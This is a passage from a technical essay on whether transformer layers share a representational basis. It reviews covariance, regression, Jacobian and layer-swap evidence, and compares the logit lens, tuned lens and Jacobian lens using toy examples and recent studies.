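A_l combines the streams into one input for the layer, C_l distributes the layer's output among the streams, and B_l mixes the old streams. All three depend partly on the input. The entries of B_l are never negative, and each row and column sums to 1, so each new stream begins as a weighted average of the old ones. *mHC* (2025), which describes this constraint, notes that with a single stream B_l is the number 1, which gives the ordinary skip connection.

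Even here, the skip path does not rotate the coordinates within a stream. B_l can average coordinate 700 of one stream with coordinate 700 of another, but it can't move either value into coordinate 701. The mixing also seems to be slight in practice. *Spectral-Sphere-Constrained Hyper-Connections* (2026) found that the learned matrices in trained models with this kind of constraint were close to the identity. A product of weights from distant layers still makes sense in such a model, but the strength of the connection also depends on how A, B and C weight the streams for a given input.

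### Why a basis should persist

A layer in an ordinary transformer can still learn to rotate the residual stream. In *interpreting GPT*, nostalgebraist imagined a model that performs the same computation as GPT-2, except that each layer first applies an arbitrary rotation to the vector from the previous layer. The rotations would preserve all the information, but the logit lens would give nonsense.

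With a skip connection, a layer that turns x into Rx must add (R − I)x, which cancels the old vector and writes the new one. If R is a quarter turn and x is (1, 0), that update is (−1, 1), which is about 1.41 times as long as x. The layer also receives only a normalized copy of x, without its original length, so it cannot produce the exact update for vectors of every length.

Nostalgebraist gave two reasons why trained models should avoid such rotations. First, each layer computes x + f(x), so it can very easily learn to leave the vector alone, which tends to keep the stream in one basis unless there is some reason to switch. Second, weight decay pushes weights toward zero and is nearly the same as a penalty on the sum of their squares. This penalty is smaller when a change is spread over many layers, so the model should learn to change its input a little at a time. For example, a single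 weight of 4 adds 16 to the penalty, while four weights of 1, each in a different layer, add only 4 in total.

Both reasons are plausible, but they rule out sudden changes better than slow ones. Rotating a vector by 2 degrees takes an update only about 3.5% as long as the vector. If each of GPT-2's 48 layers rotated a vector this much in the same direction, neighboring layers would nearly agree, but the total rotation would be 96 degrees, roughly a right angle. Weight decay might encourage this pattern, since it favors small steps over a single large one. Nostalgebraist's argument therefore explains why the logit lens works better near the top of the network than far below it, but it doesn't guarantee that distant layers encode information the same way.

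Trained models do rotate their streams to some extent, which makes the imagined rotating model less far-fetched. *Dynamics of the Transformer Residual Stream* (Fernando and Guitchounts, 2026) analyzed the Jacobians of the layers in three large models. A layer's Jacobian is the matrix of first-order effects that a small change in its input has on its output. Rotation dominated these matrices in the early layers. In the late layers they were nearly symmetric, meaning they mostly stretched or shrank changes along fixed perpendicular axes. However, a Jacobian describes only small changes around a particular state, and a layer can rotate some of these without re-encoding everything in the stream.

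### What "comparable" can mean

The claims that layers are incomparable and that they share one basis are partly about different things, so they conflict less than they seem to. Two layers might be comparable because they share coordinates, because they encode a given piece of information in the same way, or because the same vector has the same effect at both.

All layers read from and write to the residual stream in the same coordinates. A vector v that layer 5 adds is still one of the terms in the stream at layer 30, even if other layers have added vectors that cancel it. A neuron at layer 30 with input weights w therefore receives a contribution of w · v directly from layer 5, divided by the normalization factor for that context. This follows from the architecture, so it holds for any trained model with ordinary skip connections.

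Suppose layer 5 marks the subject of a sentence as plural by adding a vector u to the residual stream. If layer 12 subtracts u and adds a different vector u′, the stream still contains the information, but a probe trained to find it at layer 5 will fail at layer 30. The model has moved the information to another direction within the same coordinate system.

Elhage and colleagues saw hints that models can replace one encoding of information with another. Some MLP neurons have output weights that point almost opposite to their input weights, so when they detect a vector they write something close to its negative, which may clear space in the residual stream. Whether a model re-encodes a particular piece of information has to be tested, and the answer may differ between, say, grammatical number and the topic of the text. A layer can also write the new encoding u′ without removing the old one,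 u, which leaves both available.

Adding the same vector v at layer 5 may affect the model's output differently from adding it at layer 30. Some difference is expected even if the encoding never changes, because the layers in between can respond to v only if it is already there. *How the Residual Stream is (Not) Linear* explains that after v is added at one layer, the stream at a later layer is not simply the old stream plus v. The MLPs, normalizations and attention in between all receive a changed input, and their outputs change nonlinearly. The note concludes that there is no prior guarantee that the logit lens shows what a model is going to predict, since that would require a linear relationship between the middle layers and the last one. Methods of this kind therefore have to be judged by their results.

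The note also argues more broadly that writing the stream as a sum doesn't really help researchers, because even a network without skip connections can be written as a weighted sum of its layers' outputs, with a weight of 1 on the latest layer and 0 on the others. This is a good reply to anyone who infers the same effect from the sum alone, but it overlooks what the weights mean for shared coordinates. In a transformer, layer 3's output has a weight of 1 in the stream at layer 30. Without skip connections, its weight would be 0, and multiplying a layer 3 neuron's output weights by a layer 30 neuron's input weights would describe a connection that does not exist.

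The view that layers are incomparable is therefore wrong about coordinates in an ordinary transformer. It could still be right about encoding or effect, perhaps only for some layers and some kinds of information. A need for translators is evidence only about encoding and effect.

### A two-dimensional example

A stream with two coordinates is enough to show how these meanings come apart. Ignore normalization, and suppose that:

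- an early neuron, when active, writes (1, 0);
- the next block rotates the stream by 90 degrees, using the quarter turn R, so that (1, 0) becomes (0, 1);
- a later neuron has input weights (0, 1), and an output token has the unembedding vector (0, 1).

The correct translator here is the matrix R with no bias, because the block only applies a rotation.

| Quantity | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
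| Direct product of the two neurons' weights | (0, 1) · (1, 0) | 0 |
| Effect on the later neuron through the block | (0, 1) · R(1, 0) | 1 |
| Logit lens reading of the token before the block | (0, 1) · (1, 0) | 0 |
| Reading of the token after the translator | (0, 1) · R(1, 0) | 1 |

Someone who looked only at the direct product would conclude that the neurons are unconnected, but activating the early one raises the later one's input by 1. The logit lens also misses the effect on the token. In this example, the layers can't be compared directly, and a translator corrects the reading.

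The direct product of 0 still correctly measures what the original vector contributes directly to the later neuron. The block can rotate (1, 0) only by adding (−1, 1) to it, so the neuron receives the sum of these two vectors. The original (1, 0) arrives along the skip connection and contributes 0, while the block's update contributes 1. The direct product is wrong only as an estimate of the total, which in a deeper model is a sum over many such paths.

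No choice of coordinates shared by all the layers can reveal the hidden connection. For example, if we apply R to the whole model, the early neuron writes (0, 1), the later neuron and the token both read (−1, 0), and the block still rotates by 90 degrees. The early neuron's direct product with either the later neuron or the token is still 0, and its effect on either through the block is still 1. The block computes the rotation between the layers, so describing the model differently cannot remove it.

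A block can also produce the same four numbers without re-encoding anything. Suppose that, instead of rotating the stream, the block copies the first coordinate into the second and leaves the first unchanged. The early neuron's (1, 0) then becomes (1, 1). The direct product and the logit lens reading are still 0, the effect through the block is still 1, and a translator that makes the same copy also gives a reading of 1. But the original encoding is intact, and the block has added something new, as it might if the first coordinate stood for "France" and the second for "Paris". A translator can succeed with either kind of block, so telling them apart in a real model requires looking at how the stream itself changes from layer to layer.

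## How much do representations change from layer to layer?

Researchers have measured how the residual stream changes with depth by comparing the statistics of different layers, fitting maps between layers, following small changes through the network, and removing and reordering whole layers. Nearly all of these measurements show that neighboring layers are similar, and most show that distant layers differ. The differences are harder to interpret because a later layer may encode the same information in new directions or hold different information.

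### Covariance and rogue dimensions

A layer's covariance matrix shows how much each coordinate of the stream varies across many tokens, and how strongly each pair of coordinates varies together. Belrose and colleagues computed this matrix at the layers of Pythia 12B and scored each pair of layers with a cosine similarity:

similarity(A, B) = Σ A_ij B_ij / (‖A‖ ‖B‖)

A and B are the two covariance matrices, and ‖A‖ is the square root of the sum of A's squared entries. Dividing by these norms removes differences in overall scale. Comparing the matrices entry by entry makes sense only because all layers share coordinates. Applying the same rotation to the whole model would not change the score.

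Layer 4 of Pythia 12B introduces two dimensions that vary so much that they dominate the covariance. William Timkey and Marten van Schijndel had earlier named such outliers "rogue dimensions". They can dominate a similarity measure based on covariance. Suppose two layers each have 1,000 coordinates that vary independently with a variance of 1, except that one coordinate at the second layer has a variance of 1,000. The similarity is then only 0.06, even though the other 999 coordinates have the same variance at both layers. If both layers had the large coordinate, their similarity would be above 0.99 almost regardless of the rest.

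When Belrose and colleagues left the two rogue dimensions out of the measurement, similarity fell steadily as more layers separated the pair. They also found that the covariance often changes sharply at the final layer, which is one reason the logit lens can be inaccurate at earlier layers. The model may still need the rogue dimensions, since earlier experiments had found that deleting an outlier dimension can badly damage a model's performance.

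Covariance similarity is weak evidence about whether two layers encode features the same way, because it can be high when the encoding has changed and low when it hasn't. Take a stream with two coordinates that vary equally and independently. Rotating the stream by 90 degrees changes every encoding but leaves the covariance matrix the same, so the similarity is 1. For the opposite case, suppose an early layer encodes grammatical number in the first coordinate, with a variance of 1, and the second coordinate is empty. A later layer leaves the first coordinate alone and writes the topic of the text into the second, with a variance of 4. The similarity between the two layers is only 0.24, although the model has re-encoded nothing.

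### Using a translator at the wrong layer

A more direct test is to train a translator at one layer and use it at another. Belrose and colleagues define the transfer penalty as the resulting increase in cross-entropy, which is the logarithm of perplexity. In Pythia 12B, the penalties were low overall, especially between nearby layers. Translators usually transferred worse between layers with less similar covariance. Across pairs of layers, the rank correlation between transfer penalty and covariance similarity was −0.78.

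Unlike covariance similarity, the penalty depends on direction. It was higher when a translator trained on a layer with the rogue dimensions was tested on a layer without them than in the reverse case. One plausible reason is that a translator can use a coordinate that is always large as a constant. At a layer where that coordinate is small, the constant is missing and all of the lens's predictions shift. Some of the penalty may therefore come from the two rogue dimensions rather than from a general change in how the model encodes its predictions.

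In *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models*, Lombardo, Trimigno and Cagnoni (2026) trained tuned lenses for eight Qwen2.5 and OLMo2 models, with 1 to 32 billion parameters, and compared the translators across layers. For each layer, they found the directions of the stream in which the translator makes its largest corrections, then measured how much these directions overlap with those of the next layer. On average, the overlap rose over the first 20% of a model's depth, stayed roughly level for the next 59%, and fell over the last 21%.

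On the plateau, the tuned lens's top token came to match the model's final choice about 56% of the time, while the logit lens's matched it only 3% to 10% of the time. In the last phase, the logit lens improved to between 30% and 50%. Through the long middle stretch, neighboring layers seem to keep predictive information in similar directions, but not ones that the unembedding can read well. The directions then seem to change faster near the output. But the overlap between neighbors could stay high even if the directions turned slowly, so the plateau does not show that its first and last layers use similar directions.

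### Fitting linear maps between layers

In *Jump to Conclusions*, Yom Din, Karidi and colleagues (2023) compared layers at any distance from each other. They ran 9,000 Wikipedia sentences through the 48-layer GPT-2 and recorded the residual stream at one random position in each. For every pair of layers, they used linear regression to fit a matrix that predicts the later state from the earlier one. As a baseline, they used the earlier state itself as the prediction. If all layers encoded everything the same way and added little, this baseline would work almost as well as the fitted matrix.

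The fitted matrix did better than copying throughout the network, on 3,000 sentences not used in the regression. Yom Din and colleagues also jumped from each layer straight to the last one and applied the unembedding. Copying the state makes this the logit lens, while using the fitted matrix makes it similar to a tuned lens trained to match the final state instead of the final probabilities. From early layers, the fitted jump gave the same top token as the full model 28% to 45% of the time. Up to layer 44, its agreement with the model was more than 20 percentage points higher than with copying.

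In the 24-layer BERT, copying failed completely between most layers. BERT is a post-LN model, so this result is weaker evidence about the transformers that most language models now use.

A regression can outperform copying even if directions stay the same between layers. If every state tripled in length between two layers, copying would explain 56% of the variance at the later layer, while a matrix that multiplies by three would explain all of it. A regression can also exploit correlations, for example by adding "Paris" to its prediction whenever the earlier state encodes "France".

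Razzhigaev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues (2024), in *Your Transformer is Secretly Linear*, looked only at neighboring layers. They collected the states at two consecutive layers in matrices X and Y, with one row per token, then centered each matrix and scaled it to norm 1. Their linearity score is

1 − min_A ‖XA − Y‖²

where the minimum is over all matrices A. A score of 1 means that one matrix predicts the next layer's states perfectly. In GPT, LLaMA, OPT, BLOOM and other models, the scores were close to 1, typically around 0.99.

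Most of this linearity comes from the skip connection. Suppose the stream has a typical length of 10, and the next layer adds an update of length 1 that is unrelated to the current state. The new state then has a variance of 101, and 100 of that comes from the old state. Copying the old state therefore gives a linearity score of 100/101, or 0.99, even though no matrix can predict any part of the update. When Razzhigaev and colleagues subtracted the old state and fitted only the update, the score fell substantially. They also found that the updates were very small compared with the stream.

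In *The Depth Flow of Token Representations Is Nonlinear*, Quemy (2026) measured the update alone in two small models, Pythia-160M and Pythia-410M. Much of the analysis follows averages from layer to layer, such as the average of the stream over all positions where "dog" comes next. In Pythia-160M, an affine map explained 57% to 91% of the change in these averages at each step, and a nonlinear map added at most about three percentage points. For individual states, which keep the details of their context, the nonlinear share was larger, with a median of 17% across layers. Averaging over contexts therefore makes layers look more linear than they are on any particular text.

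The part that a linear map misses also affects what the model predicts. In *On the Geometric Structure of Layer Updates in Deep Language Models*, Yoo (2026) fitted a separate map around each state, using its nearest neighbors, and ran the rest of the model on the map's output instead of the real layer's. States with larger fitting errors generally led to larger changes in the final predictions. The average rank correlation was between 0.80 and 0.91 in four Pythia models but only 0.32 in DistilGPT2. Some correlation is unsurprising, since larger errors tend to have larger effects, but it is still a good reason not to treat the last few percent as noise.

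We can infer little about distant layers from a score of 0.99 between neighbors. If each of 48 steps lost another 1% of the remaining variance, a chain of linear maps would retain only about 62% of the original variance. More importantly, a linear map can still change the representation. A rotation is linear, so a model that slowly rotated its residual stream would score 1 at every step, however far apart its first and last layers ended up.

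Lombardo and colleagues found that updates are nearly perpendicular to the residual stream at every depth, which is some evidence against sudden rotations. An update that rotated the whole state by 90 degrees without changing its length would have a cosine of −0.71 with the state before the update, while a 2-degree rotation would give only −0.02. Nearly perpendicular updates are therefore hard to reconcile with a large rotation of the whole state at a single layer, but they fit slow rotation and the steady addition of new information equally well.

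### How layers transform small changes

A layer's Jacobian describes how the layer transforms small changes to the residual stream, such as those made by a neuron's output. Fernando and Guitchounts computed Jacobians for every layer of Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo 3 7B and Gemma 4 E4B at the last token of each of 1,000 Wikipedia passages, then averaged each layer's Jacobians across passages.

Any matrix maps some set of perpendicular input directions to perpendicular output directions, stretching each by a factor called its singular value. Self-alignment compares the 64 input directions that a layer stretches most with the 64 output directions they map to. It is 1 if the two sets span the same subspace. For unrelated subspaces in Llama's 4,096-dimensional stream, it is about 64/4,096, or 0.016.

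If representations have two coordinates and self-alignment uses only the most stretched direction, a layer that maps (1, 0) to (3, 0) and leaves (0, 1) unchanged has a self-alignment of 1. A layer that maps (1, 0) to (0, 3) and (0, 1) to (−1, 0) has a self-alignment of 0.

Fernando and Guitchounts describe layers with low scores as rotators and layers with high scores as nearly symmetric. Their averages for different parts of each model are:

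| Model | Early layers | Middle layers | Late layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3 7B, untrained | 0.64 | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| OLMo 3 7B, trained | 0.43 | 0.65 | 0.86 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.07 | 0.30 | 0.56 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 0.005 | 0.06 | 0.66 |

The untrained OLMo, which has the same architecture but random weights, passes small changes along almost as they are beyond its first few layers. Training lowers self-alignment most in the early and middle layers, so the strong redirection there is learned.

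Much of the symmetry in late layers comes from the skip connection, which adds an identity matrix to each Jacobian. Without that identity, self-alignment in Llama stays below about 0.20 at every depth. The norm of the block's own contribution, as a fraction of the norm of the whole Jacobian, falls from 0.96 to 0.52 with depth. Late blocks still redirect small changes, but the copy carried by the skip connection makes up a larger share of the result than in early layers.

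"Rotation" describes the early layers only loosely. For example, a block might leave the first coordinate unchanged and add ten times its value to the second. The old encoding is still there, but self-alignment is only 0.04 because the strongest output lies along a new direction. We therefore can't tell from a low score whether a layer has re-encoded information or copied it to a new direction.

Fernando and Guitchounts also report that about 98% of the eigenvalues of the averaged Jacobians are complex, which they interpret as a sign of rotation. A 4,096 × 4,096 matrix of random Gaussian numbers would have about 99% complex eigenvalues, so this figure alone is not evidence of a learned rotation.

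Multiplying the Jacobians of successive layers estimates what happens to a small change by the end of the network. To count how many directions matter in the result, Fernando and Guitchounts use the effective rank. If p_i is the i-th squared singular value divided by the sum of them all,

effective rank = exp(−Σ p_i log p_i)

A matrix with ten equally strong directions has an effective rank of 10. Llama's last layer alone has an effective rank of about 436 out of a possible 4,096, but the product of all 32 layers has an effective rank of only 6.7. For Gemma, the product has an effective rank of 5.9 out of a possible 2,560. For OLMo, the product's effective rank is about 326 before training and about 42 after, so training causes much of the collapse.

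An effective rank of 7 rules out anything close to a rotation across the full depth, at least for small changes. A rotation would preserve the strength of every direction, so the effective rank would be 4,096. This is evidence against the idea that early and late layers hold the same content along different axes.

A low effective rank does not rule out an invertible map. A matrix that stretched seven directions by a factor of 1,000 and left the other 4,089 unchanged would have an effective rank of about 7.1 and still be exactly invertible. In practice, though, anyone using the inverse would have to recover most of the early state from variations a thousand times smaller than the largest ones, and minor errors in the map could swamp them. The same map would also have to fit every context, even though the Jacobian changes with the state.

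The estimate leaves out everything that attention moves between positions, because each token was alone in its context. It also multiplies averaged Jacobians, which is different from averaging the products for individual texts. The figure of 7 describes the average response to small changes at one position, and does not mean that the final state contains only seven pieces of information from the first.

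### Removing and reordering layers

If neighboring layers use compatible encodings, the model should tolerate having one removed or two swapped. Belrose and colleagues removed each of the 32 layers of Pythia 6.9B in turn. Only the first was crucial, and removing any other barely increased perplexity.

*The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs* (Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark, 2024) reports the effects of deleting individual layers and swapping each pair of neighboring layers in four GPT-2 and four Pythia models. The models kept 72% to 95% of their original prediction accuracy without further training. But removing or moving the first layer was catastrophic, and so was swapping the last two layers in Pythia, though not in GPT-2. In the middle layers, swapping two layers did less harm than deleting one.

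The swap result is more informative than the deletion result. When layer 16 runs before layer 15, its input lacks layer 15's update, but layer 16 still does something useful. Deletion mainly tests how much a single update matters, and the updates are small. Lad and colleagues suspect that residual connections also let a model spread its work over many short paths, so that damage to one has little effect on the others. A model could be robust in this way even if its layers encoded some things differently.

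*Do Depth-Grown Models Overcome the Curse of Depth?* (2025) swapped blocks of consecutive layers. Ordinary models tolerated swaps of single layers, except near the input, but their accuracy fell quickly as the blocks grew, and swapping eight-layer blocks in the middle reduced it to chance. Models that had gained layers during training lost fairly little accuracy with blocks of up to four layers, and stayed above chance even with blocks of eight. How far a layer can move therefore depends partly on how the model was trained, even among models with the same kind of residual stream.

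*No Free Swap* (2026) distinguishes between swapping the order of two layers and running one in place of the other. Reordering is less disruptive, since both layers still run. The difference in disruption was negligible in models with absolute position embeddings and largest in deep, well-trained models with rotary embeddings, which encode position inside attention. Two layers may therefore accept compatible states as input but compute different things.

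Layers may also be easy to reorder because they don't depend on each other. *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (2025) used causal interventions to test whether later layers build on what earlier ones have just computed, and found that in the second half of the models they largely do not. A layer that makes little use of its neighbor's output will work about as well before that neighbor as after it, so being able to swap them doesn't show whether information from much earlier layers has kept its encoding.

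### Stages of depth

Several recent studies divide the network into stages, with boundaries at broadly similar depths. *Programs-of-Layers in LLMs through the Lens of Cortical Areas* (2026) compared the token distributions decoded from different layers of a 36-layer model, and also tested what happened when the model skipped or repeated blocks of layers. Both methods gave boundaries at layers 6 and 25. Skipping or repeating a block that spanned layer 6 made accuracy collapse, while skipping layers after 25 had little effect on it.

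These boundaries lie at 17% and 69% of the model's depth, only roughly matching the averages of about 20% and 79% that Lombardo and colleagues found. The stages may not all grow in proportion to model size. Lombardo and colleagues found that the extra layers in deeper models mostly lengthen the middle stage, while the first and last stages take a nearly fixed number of layers. However, *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* fitted linear maps between models of different depths and found that layers at the same relative position correspond best.

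Lys, Gripon and colleagues (2026), in *Residual Connections and the Causal Shift*, used the logit lens to decode Gemma-2-2B's residual stream at each layer on 1,000 Wikipedia sequences. They checked whether the top five tokens included the current token or the next one. In a sample passage, layers 0 to 6 decoded mostly to the current token, and layers 21 to 26 decoded mostly to the next token or something related. Many layers in between gave no meaningful match. The paper places the changeover at around layer 17 of 26 and reports similar transitions at other depths in Llama-3.2-3B and Mistral-7B. This is a change in the stream's content, because "the current token is *musical*" and "the next token is *instrument*" are different pieces of information.

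The token position that holds a piece of information can also change from layer to layer. Haim and McNamee (2026), in *Depth-Wise Emergence of Prediction-Centric Geometry in Large Language Models*, gave Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen 2.5 7B questions such as which month comes four months after May. They tried to change the answer by adding one of two kinds of vector to the residual stream. The first was the average difference between the states of two input months, which they added at the month's token. The second was the average difference between the final-token states that lead to two different answers, which they added at the final token.

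Edits to the input month worked in roughly the first two thirds of the layers, and edits to the answer worked in roughly the last third. Late edits to the input month may have failed because attention had already carried the information to the final token. This is a simpler explanation than a change of encoding two thirds of the way through, because Haim and McNamee computed new vectors for every layer, so each edit already used that layer's own encoding.

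*Beyond Adjacent Layers* (2026) studied thirteen models and found that early and late layers resemble each other, with a long run of similar layers in between, a pattern that differs from steady drift. It attributes this to pre-LayerNorm, under which the stream grows with depth and each layer changes it relatively less, until the last layers move back toward the embedding. In Pythia 12B, by contrast, the covariances of different layers became less similar as the distance between layers increased, once the rogue dimensions were removed. The two results need not conflict. In a model that uses the same matrix for embedding and unembedding, early states may lie near the vector for the current token and late states near the vector for the next one. Early and late states would then occupy the same region of the stream while holding different information.

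### Which kind of comparability each measurement tests

None of these experiments tests whether layers share coordinates, which follows from the skip connections. They bear on the other two meanings of "comparable", whether layers encode information in the same way and whether the same change has the same effect:

| Measurement | What it compares | What it can show |
|---|---|---|
| Covariance similarity | Directions in which the stream varies most | Encoding, but only indirectly |
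| Transfer penalty | One translator at two layers | Encoding of next-token predictions |
| Copying against linear regression | Whole states at two layers | Whether states stay the same or change predictably |
| Jacobians | Small changes before and after one or more layers | Effect, near typical states |
| Deleting and swapping layers | Model output with layers missing or out of order | Whether a layer still works on a state from another depth |

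Measurements of encoding and of effect agree most closely on adjacent layers in the middle of the network, where translators transfer with little loss, copying preserves most of the state, and swapping layers does little harm in most models. Both also show that the first layer or two and the last few are unusual. The evidence for change over longer distances is strong, but most of it comes from whole states, whose content changes along with any encoding. A direct test of representational drift would have to follow one piece of information across layers with one fixed probe.

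## Does the tuned lens undo a change of basis or guess the answer early?

The tuned lens has a separate translator for each layer, so it can't directly test for drift, which would require a fixed probe. A translator may re-express what its layer already encodes, predict what the later layers will compute, or do both. Belrose and colleagues describe translators in the first way, but much of the later evidence fits the second better.

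### The France and Paris example

In a toy model with a two-coordinate residual stream and no normalization, the unembedding vector is (1, 0) for "France" and (0, 1) for "Paris". On the prompt "The capital of France is", the state at a middle layer is (1, 0). A later block multiplies the first coordinate by three and adds the result to the second. The final state is (1, 3), so the model answers "Paris".

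The logit lens decodes the middle state as "France". The translator that reproduces the final state for every input has no bias, and its matrix A has the rows (1, 0) and (3, 1):

A (1, 0) = (1, 3)

The tuned lens therefore gives "Paris" at the middle layer. Its translator has learned part of what the later block does. The 3 in the matrix looks like a change of basis because it sends axis 1 to axis 2, but the block leaves "France" on axis 1 at its old strength, where a later neuron can read it with the same input weights as before.

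If the block had instead moved "France" from axis 1 to axis 2, a good translator would also map axis 1 to axis 2, but the right reading would be "France".

An affine map can't store a separate lookup for every fact, but it can often guess the answer without one. Suppose the state encodes both a country and a request for its capital. The translator can raise the logit of every capital by 2 when the request is present, and the logit of every word associated with France by 2 when France is present. "Tokyo" and "Lyon" each gain 2, while "Paris" gains 4 and ranks first. The model itself may find the answer in a different way.

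The two explanations make different predictions when the model has to work out an intermediate concept before it can answer. If a translator only re-expresses what is in the stream, the lens should show that concept while the model is using it. If the translator predicts what later layers will compute, the lens should show the final answer instead.

### The original causal tests

Belrose and colleagues addressed a different problem, that a probe can rely on features the model doesn't use. They developed causal basis extraction to find the directions that are important for the tuned lens's predictions, then tested whether those directions are also important for the model's predictions.

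The method first defines the influence of a direction. Let f be the lens and v a vector of length 1. Erasing v from a state sets the state's component along v to its average over the dataset. If v is (1, 0) and the first coordinate averages 0.5, for example, erasing v turns (2, 5) into (0.5, 5). The influence of v is the average change in the lens's output:

influence(v) = average of D( f(h) ‖ f(h with v erased) )

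An optimizer ranks perpendicular directions by how much the lens depends on them. It first searches for the most influential direction, then repeatedly searches for the most influential direction perpendicular to all those already found. Each search uses the same 131,072 tokens from the Pile.

Belrose and colleagues then erased each direction from the model's own residual stream, at every token position, and ran the remaining layers. At layer 18 of Pythia 410M, the rank correlation between a direction's influence on the lens and on the model was 0.89. They found no direction that strongly influenced the lens but had little effect on the model. The model was somewhat more sensitive than the lens overall, and erasing even the least influential directions changed its output by at least 0.002 bits. This may be because attention in later layers can carry information to other positions, while the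 lens uses only one position.

In a second test, Belrose and colleagues checked whether the lens and the model change in the same way when a state is edited. For each layer of Pythia 160M, they took the subspace spanned by the ten most influential directions and replaced a state's component in that subspace with the component from another randomly chosen text. The resulting change in the lens's output is the stimulus, and the change in the model's output is the response. Stimulus-response alignment is a cosine similarity between the two, computed on changes in log probability and weighted toward tokens to which the model gives high probability. If an edit doubles the odds of "dog" in the lens and triples them in the model, while all other tokens keep their relative probabilities, the alignment is 1. If the edit instead halves the odds in the model, the alignment is −1.

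Alignment rose with depth and was somewhat higher with the tuned lens than with the logit lens at every layer. Together with the correlation of 0.89, this is good evidence that the tuned lens relies on features the model itself uses.

However, neither test can distinguish re-encoding from anticipation. In the France example, suppose the first coordinate averages 0.1 over the dataset. Erasing axis 1 turns the middle state into (0.1, 0), which the translator and the block both map to (0.1, 0.3). The lens and the model both lose "Paris", so their influences are equal and their changes are perfectly aligned, although no encoding has changed. A lens that copied the remaining layers exactly would get perfect scores on both tests. High scores therefore show that the translator imitates the later layers well, whatever those layers do.

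### How the Jacobian lens works

Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic introduced a newer lens, the Jacobian lens or J-lens, in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (July 2026). It is designed to avoid guessing the answer early by measuring a state's effects on the model's output instead of fitting predictions. It estimates which words a state at a given layer would, on average, make the model more likely to produce, either immediately or later in the text.

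The calculation starts with one text and one position t. A small change to the residual stream at layer l and position t passes through the remaining layers and changes the final stream at t and at every later position. For each of these positions t′, a Jacobian gives the first-order effect. The J-lens averages these Jacobians over later positions, over starting positions and over texts:

J_l = average of ∂h_final(t′) / ∂h_l(t), for t′ ≥ t

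Gurnee and colleagues used 1,000 texts of 128 tokens each. The result is one square matrix per layer, which replaces all of the remaining layers:

JacobianLens_l(h_l) = W_U Norm(J_l h_l)

Setting J_l to the identity gives the logit lens. The tuned lens replaces J_l with a trained matrix and adds a bias. The J-lens has no bias and is not trained to match the model's predictions. Fernando and Guitchounts averaged each layer's Jacobians and then multiplied the averages. The J-lens instead averages the full effect on each text, including what attention carries to later positions.

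Averaging over texts is meant to separate a general tendency from the use of a concept in one context. If the block in the France example added "Paris" only when the text required the name of a capital, and one text in fifty did, the average effect would be 3/50, or 0.06. The J-lens would then map (1, 0) to (1, 0.06) and give "France".

A Jacobian can also differ from a fitted map even when both use the same texts. Suppose the block adds 3 to the second coordinate whenever the first is above 0.5. The dataset contains only the states (0, 0) and (1, 0), which the block turns into (0, 0) and (1, 3). A fitted translator learns to add three times the first coordinate to the second, as before. But a tiny change to a first coordinate of 0 or 1 does not move it across 0.5, so the Jacobian is the identity at both states and the J-lens gives "France".

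*A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*, which Anthropic invited, makes this argument in general terms. A regression predicts the model's final representation from its current one, so it picks up associations that later layers compute. The J-lens measures the effect of a very small change, which isn't enough to set off most of that computation. But this only partly keeps those associations out of the J-lens. If the block multiplies by three in every context, its Jacobian equals the translator's matrix, and the J-lens gives "Paris" too.

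### The three lenses on Claude

Gurnee and colleagues compared the logit lens, the tuned lens and the J-lens on Anthropic's Claude models, mainly Sonnet 4.5. To answer "red" to one of their prompts, the model must first identify Mars. The J-lens gives "color", then "Mars", then "red". The logit lens also gives "Mars" and "red" in the upper layers, but it gives meaningless fragments below 58% of the network's depth. The tuned lens gives "red" from 38% onward. "Mars" appears in some of its readings, but at lower ranks.

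They chose these example prompts to illustrate the differences, so the broader tests matter more. They assembled six sets of prompts in which the model should compute a known concept that appears in neither the input nor the output. The sets covered multi-step facts, word associations, translation, order of operations in arithmetic, rhyming poetry and typing errors. A lens recovers a concept at k if the concept is among its top k tokens at any layer. The score combines the recovery rates over a range of k, and a lens that always ranked the concept first would score 1.

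The J-lens scored highest on all six sets. Its lead over the logit lens was modest on multi-step facts and associations and substantial on the other four. The tuned lens scored below both and recovered almost nothing on associations and poetry. In those two sets, Gurnee and colleagues read the state at a period or a line break, where the next token carries little information about the concept. A lens trained to predict the next token is unlikely to show anything else there.

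A concept that appears in a lens's reading may still play no part in the model's computation, so Gurnee and colleagues also edited the residual stream. Each lens assigns every token a vector at each layer, which for the J-lens is the token's row of W_U J_l. In the ablation test, they removed the state's component along the intermediate concept's vector and measured how much the model's output changed. On multi-step facts, ablating with the J-lens vector changed the output about twice as much as ablating with the vector from either of the other lenses.

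The swap test exchanges the amounts of two concepts in the state and leaves the rest alone. If the vectors for "Mars" and "Venus" were (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), the swap would turn (3, 1, 5) into (1, 3, 5). The test measures how often the model then gives the answer that fits the new concept. In Claude models of three sizes, swaps along J-lens vectors succeeded substantially more often than those along the other lenses' vectors.

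The tuned lens did best at predicting the model's own next token:

| Test | Logit lens | Tuned lens | J-lens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recovering intermediate concepts | Second | Last | Best on all six sets |
| Effect of ablation on multi-step facts | About half the J-lens effect | About half the J-lens effect | Largest |
| Changing the answer by swapping concepts | Less often | Less often | Most often |
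| Matching the model's next-token prediction | Second through most of the network | Best at every depth | Worst through most of the network |

Each lens's design helps it on some of these tests. The tuned lens is trained to match the next-token distribution, so its win on that test is expected. The J-lens vector for a token is, on average, the direction that most raises that token's score, so a large effect from removing it is also partly expected. The swap results are harder to explain by the lens's design, because a swap has to change the answer to a different word that is not used in the edit.

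These results are strong evidence that the tuned lens anticipates the answer on such prompts. It ranks the final answer first at depths where an intermediate concept is readable and where changing that concept changes the answer. The state might already contain both the concept and the answer at those depths. However, the review notes that swapping the concept in the middle layers changed the output more reliably than swapping the answer, which suggests that the model is using "Mars" more than "red" there.

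### Early translators and their biases

Gurnee and colleagues also compared the token vectors of the three lenses. In the first third of the network, the tuned lens and logit lens vectors had a cosine similarity of about 0.9, but the two lenses gave very different predictions. The cosine depends only on the translator's matrix, not its bias. When Gurnee and colleagues removed the bias, the KL divergence between the two lenses fell to nearly zero.

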